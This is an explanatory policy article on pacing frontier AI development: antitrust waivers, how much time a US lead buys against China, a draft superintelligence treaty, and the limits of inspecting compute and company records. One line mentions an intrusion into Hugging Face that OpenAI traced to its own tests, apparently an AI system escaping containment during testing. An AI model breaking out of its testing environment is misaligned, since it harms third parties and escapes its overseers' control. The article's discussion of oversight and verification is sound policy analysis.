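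Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. A waiver limited to exchanging safety information would protect companies that warn one another about a dangerous test result, but it wouldn't let them agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Congress would have to exempt such an agreement explicitly, and could require officials to approve the terms and attend the meetings. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

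The government could also set the limit itself. Companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Legislation is therefore legally safer than an agreement for companies that want a common pace, although critics may accuse companies that lobby together of writing rules to protect themselves.

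### Would a slowdown hand the lead to a rival?

Amodei supports pacing but opposes a pause. In his November essay, which Lifland quotes, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely.

A country that slows down alone can gain no more time than its lead over its rivals. If American developers have a six-month lead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, China catches up after a year. By then American AI has made six months' progress, so the slowdown has gained six months. At a quarter of the old speed, China catches up after eight months, and the slowdown again gains six. The American lead may well be shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. The United States could gain more time if export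 controls held China back, or if Chinese developers depended on copying American models and so slowed down too.

The AI Futures Project draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland and colleagues would pause American AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

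Amodei and Lifland disagree about how hard alignment is. Rules among democracies might nearly suffice if alignment takes a year or two of work, but no plausible American lead is long enough if it takes a decade. A unilateral pause would also use up some of that lead before anyone knows whether China will respond, and the lead may be part of the United States' bargaining power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty with a detailed commentary in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids anyone to develop superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. They would also track AI chips, monitor their use, and prohibit research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing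 power. The institute accepts that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, but considers the alternative worse.

The institute's proposal is far stricter than Amodei's plan, under which companies would keep training better models. The limit is low to leave a margin for more efficient methods that inspectors fail to notice. But governments would have to give up much more, and those that don't share the institute's view of the danger have little reason to agree.

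So far the two governments have discussed a much narrower agreement. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May 2026 that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. It would be easier to keep, because neither government gains when terrorists get such a model. It also wouldn't require either government to slow down, and China had dismissed the idea of slowing down by September.

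### What inspectors can detect

Inspectors can find large computing facilities more easily than they can tell what happens inside them. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city, and its construction is visible in satellite images. A few factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips from factory to owner. Chips already sold would be harder to find, and smugglers have taken some to China despite American export controls. A developer could also hide a project by splitting it across several smaller sites.

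The same chips can train a new model, run safety experiments or answer customers' questions. To tell these uses apart, inspectors need a company's internal records or insiders who understand its work. Evaluators with employee-like access could compare the records with what they see and notice a new model months before its release. They would be less likely to notice a researcher's idea for training the same model with half the computation, which might never appear in records of chip use.

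Evaluators also depend on the company's own knowledge of what its systems are doing, which can be poor even when the company isn't trying to hide anything. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests.

A treaty would have to work between governments that might well try to hide something. Amodei's evaluators are in American companies by invitation, but under a treaty the Chinese and American governments would both have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive facilities. Counting chips and measuring electricity reveal fewer secrets than reading research records, so governments may accept those checks first. Such checks suit a limit on very large training runs, but they couldn't enforce a 60-day wait before a company uses a new model in its own research, because a model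 runs on the same chips in the same building whether it serves its developer or the public.
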